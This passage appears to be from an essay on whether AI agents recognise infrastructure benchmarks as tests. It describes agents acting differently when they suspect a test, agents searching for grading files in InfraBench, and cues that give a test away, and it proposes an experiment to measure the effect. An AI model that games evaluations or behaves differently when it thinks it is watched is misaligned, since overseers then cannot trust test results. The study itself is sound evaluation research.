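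The 96 percent figure doesn't carry over directly to infrastructure tasks, because a request to add a log filter to a Terraform file contains no obvious moral trap. The figure also counts cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, which is weaker than being sure of it or acting on it. To interpret the figure, a reader would need to know how often the same model suspects a test during ordinary work. A model that suspects a test almost everywhere can't tell tests from real work, so its suspicion may do little to make its behavior differ between the two.

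An agent that recognises it is being tested could score higher or lower on an infrastructure benchmark than it otherwise would. It may delete a database more readily if it believes the database holds no real customers' data. If it expects a strict verifier, it may check its work more carefully than it would for a company. It may also look for the grading files, as some agents did in InfraBench, although nobody has shown that those agents had recognised a test.

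Real projects and real resources plausibly make a test harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a short news summary, advises developers to use realistic tool responses and data because inconsistencies can reveal that a scenario is a test. Emulators produce such inconsistencies, for example by restoring a deleted storage container without its contents. A live account removes this kind of clue because the provider's own systems send the replies. The summary does not report how much realistic responses help.

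A live account still leaves many other clues that the task is a test. Every resource may be an hour old, the log may contain no human activity, and the project may be a well-known demonstration from GitHub. The instruction may be unusually complete, with one neat fault and a request to submit a diagnosis. When the SREGym agent blamed a network rule, it named a Linux tool that engineers mainly use to simulate slow connections in tests. The agent may only have matched a familiar symptom, but its guess makes more sense in a benchmark than in a company's production system.

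Realism probably makes an agent less likely to recognize a test when false replies are the main clue, but has much less effect when the situation itself looks like a test. A builder can measure this by running the same tasks, with the same permissions and verifier, in two live accounts. One would be new and empty, with resource names that mention the benchmark. The other would have ordinary names, unrelated projects and several weeks of activity by people. Any extra clutter that makes the tasks harder would have to be in both accounts.

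The builder should compare what the agents do in the two accounts, such as how often they delete data or check a repair, as well as how often they mention being tested. The Institute found that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so a transcript with no mention of a test is weak evidence that the agent didn't suspect one.
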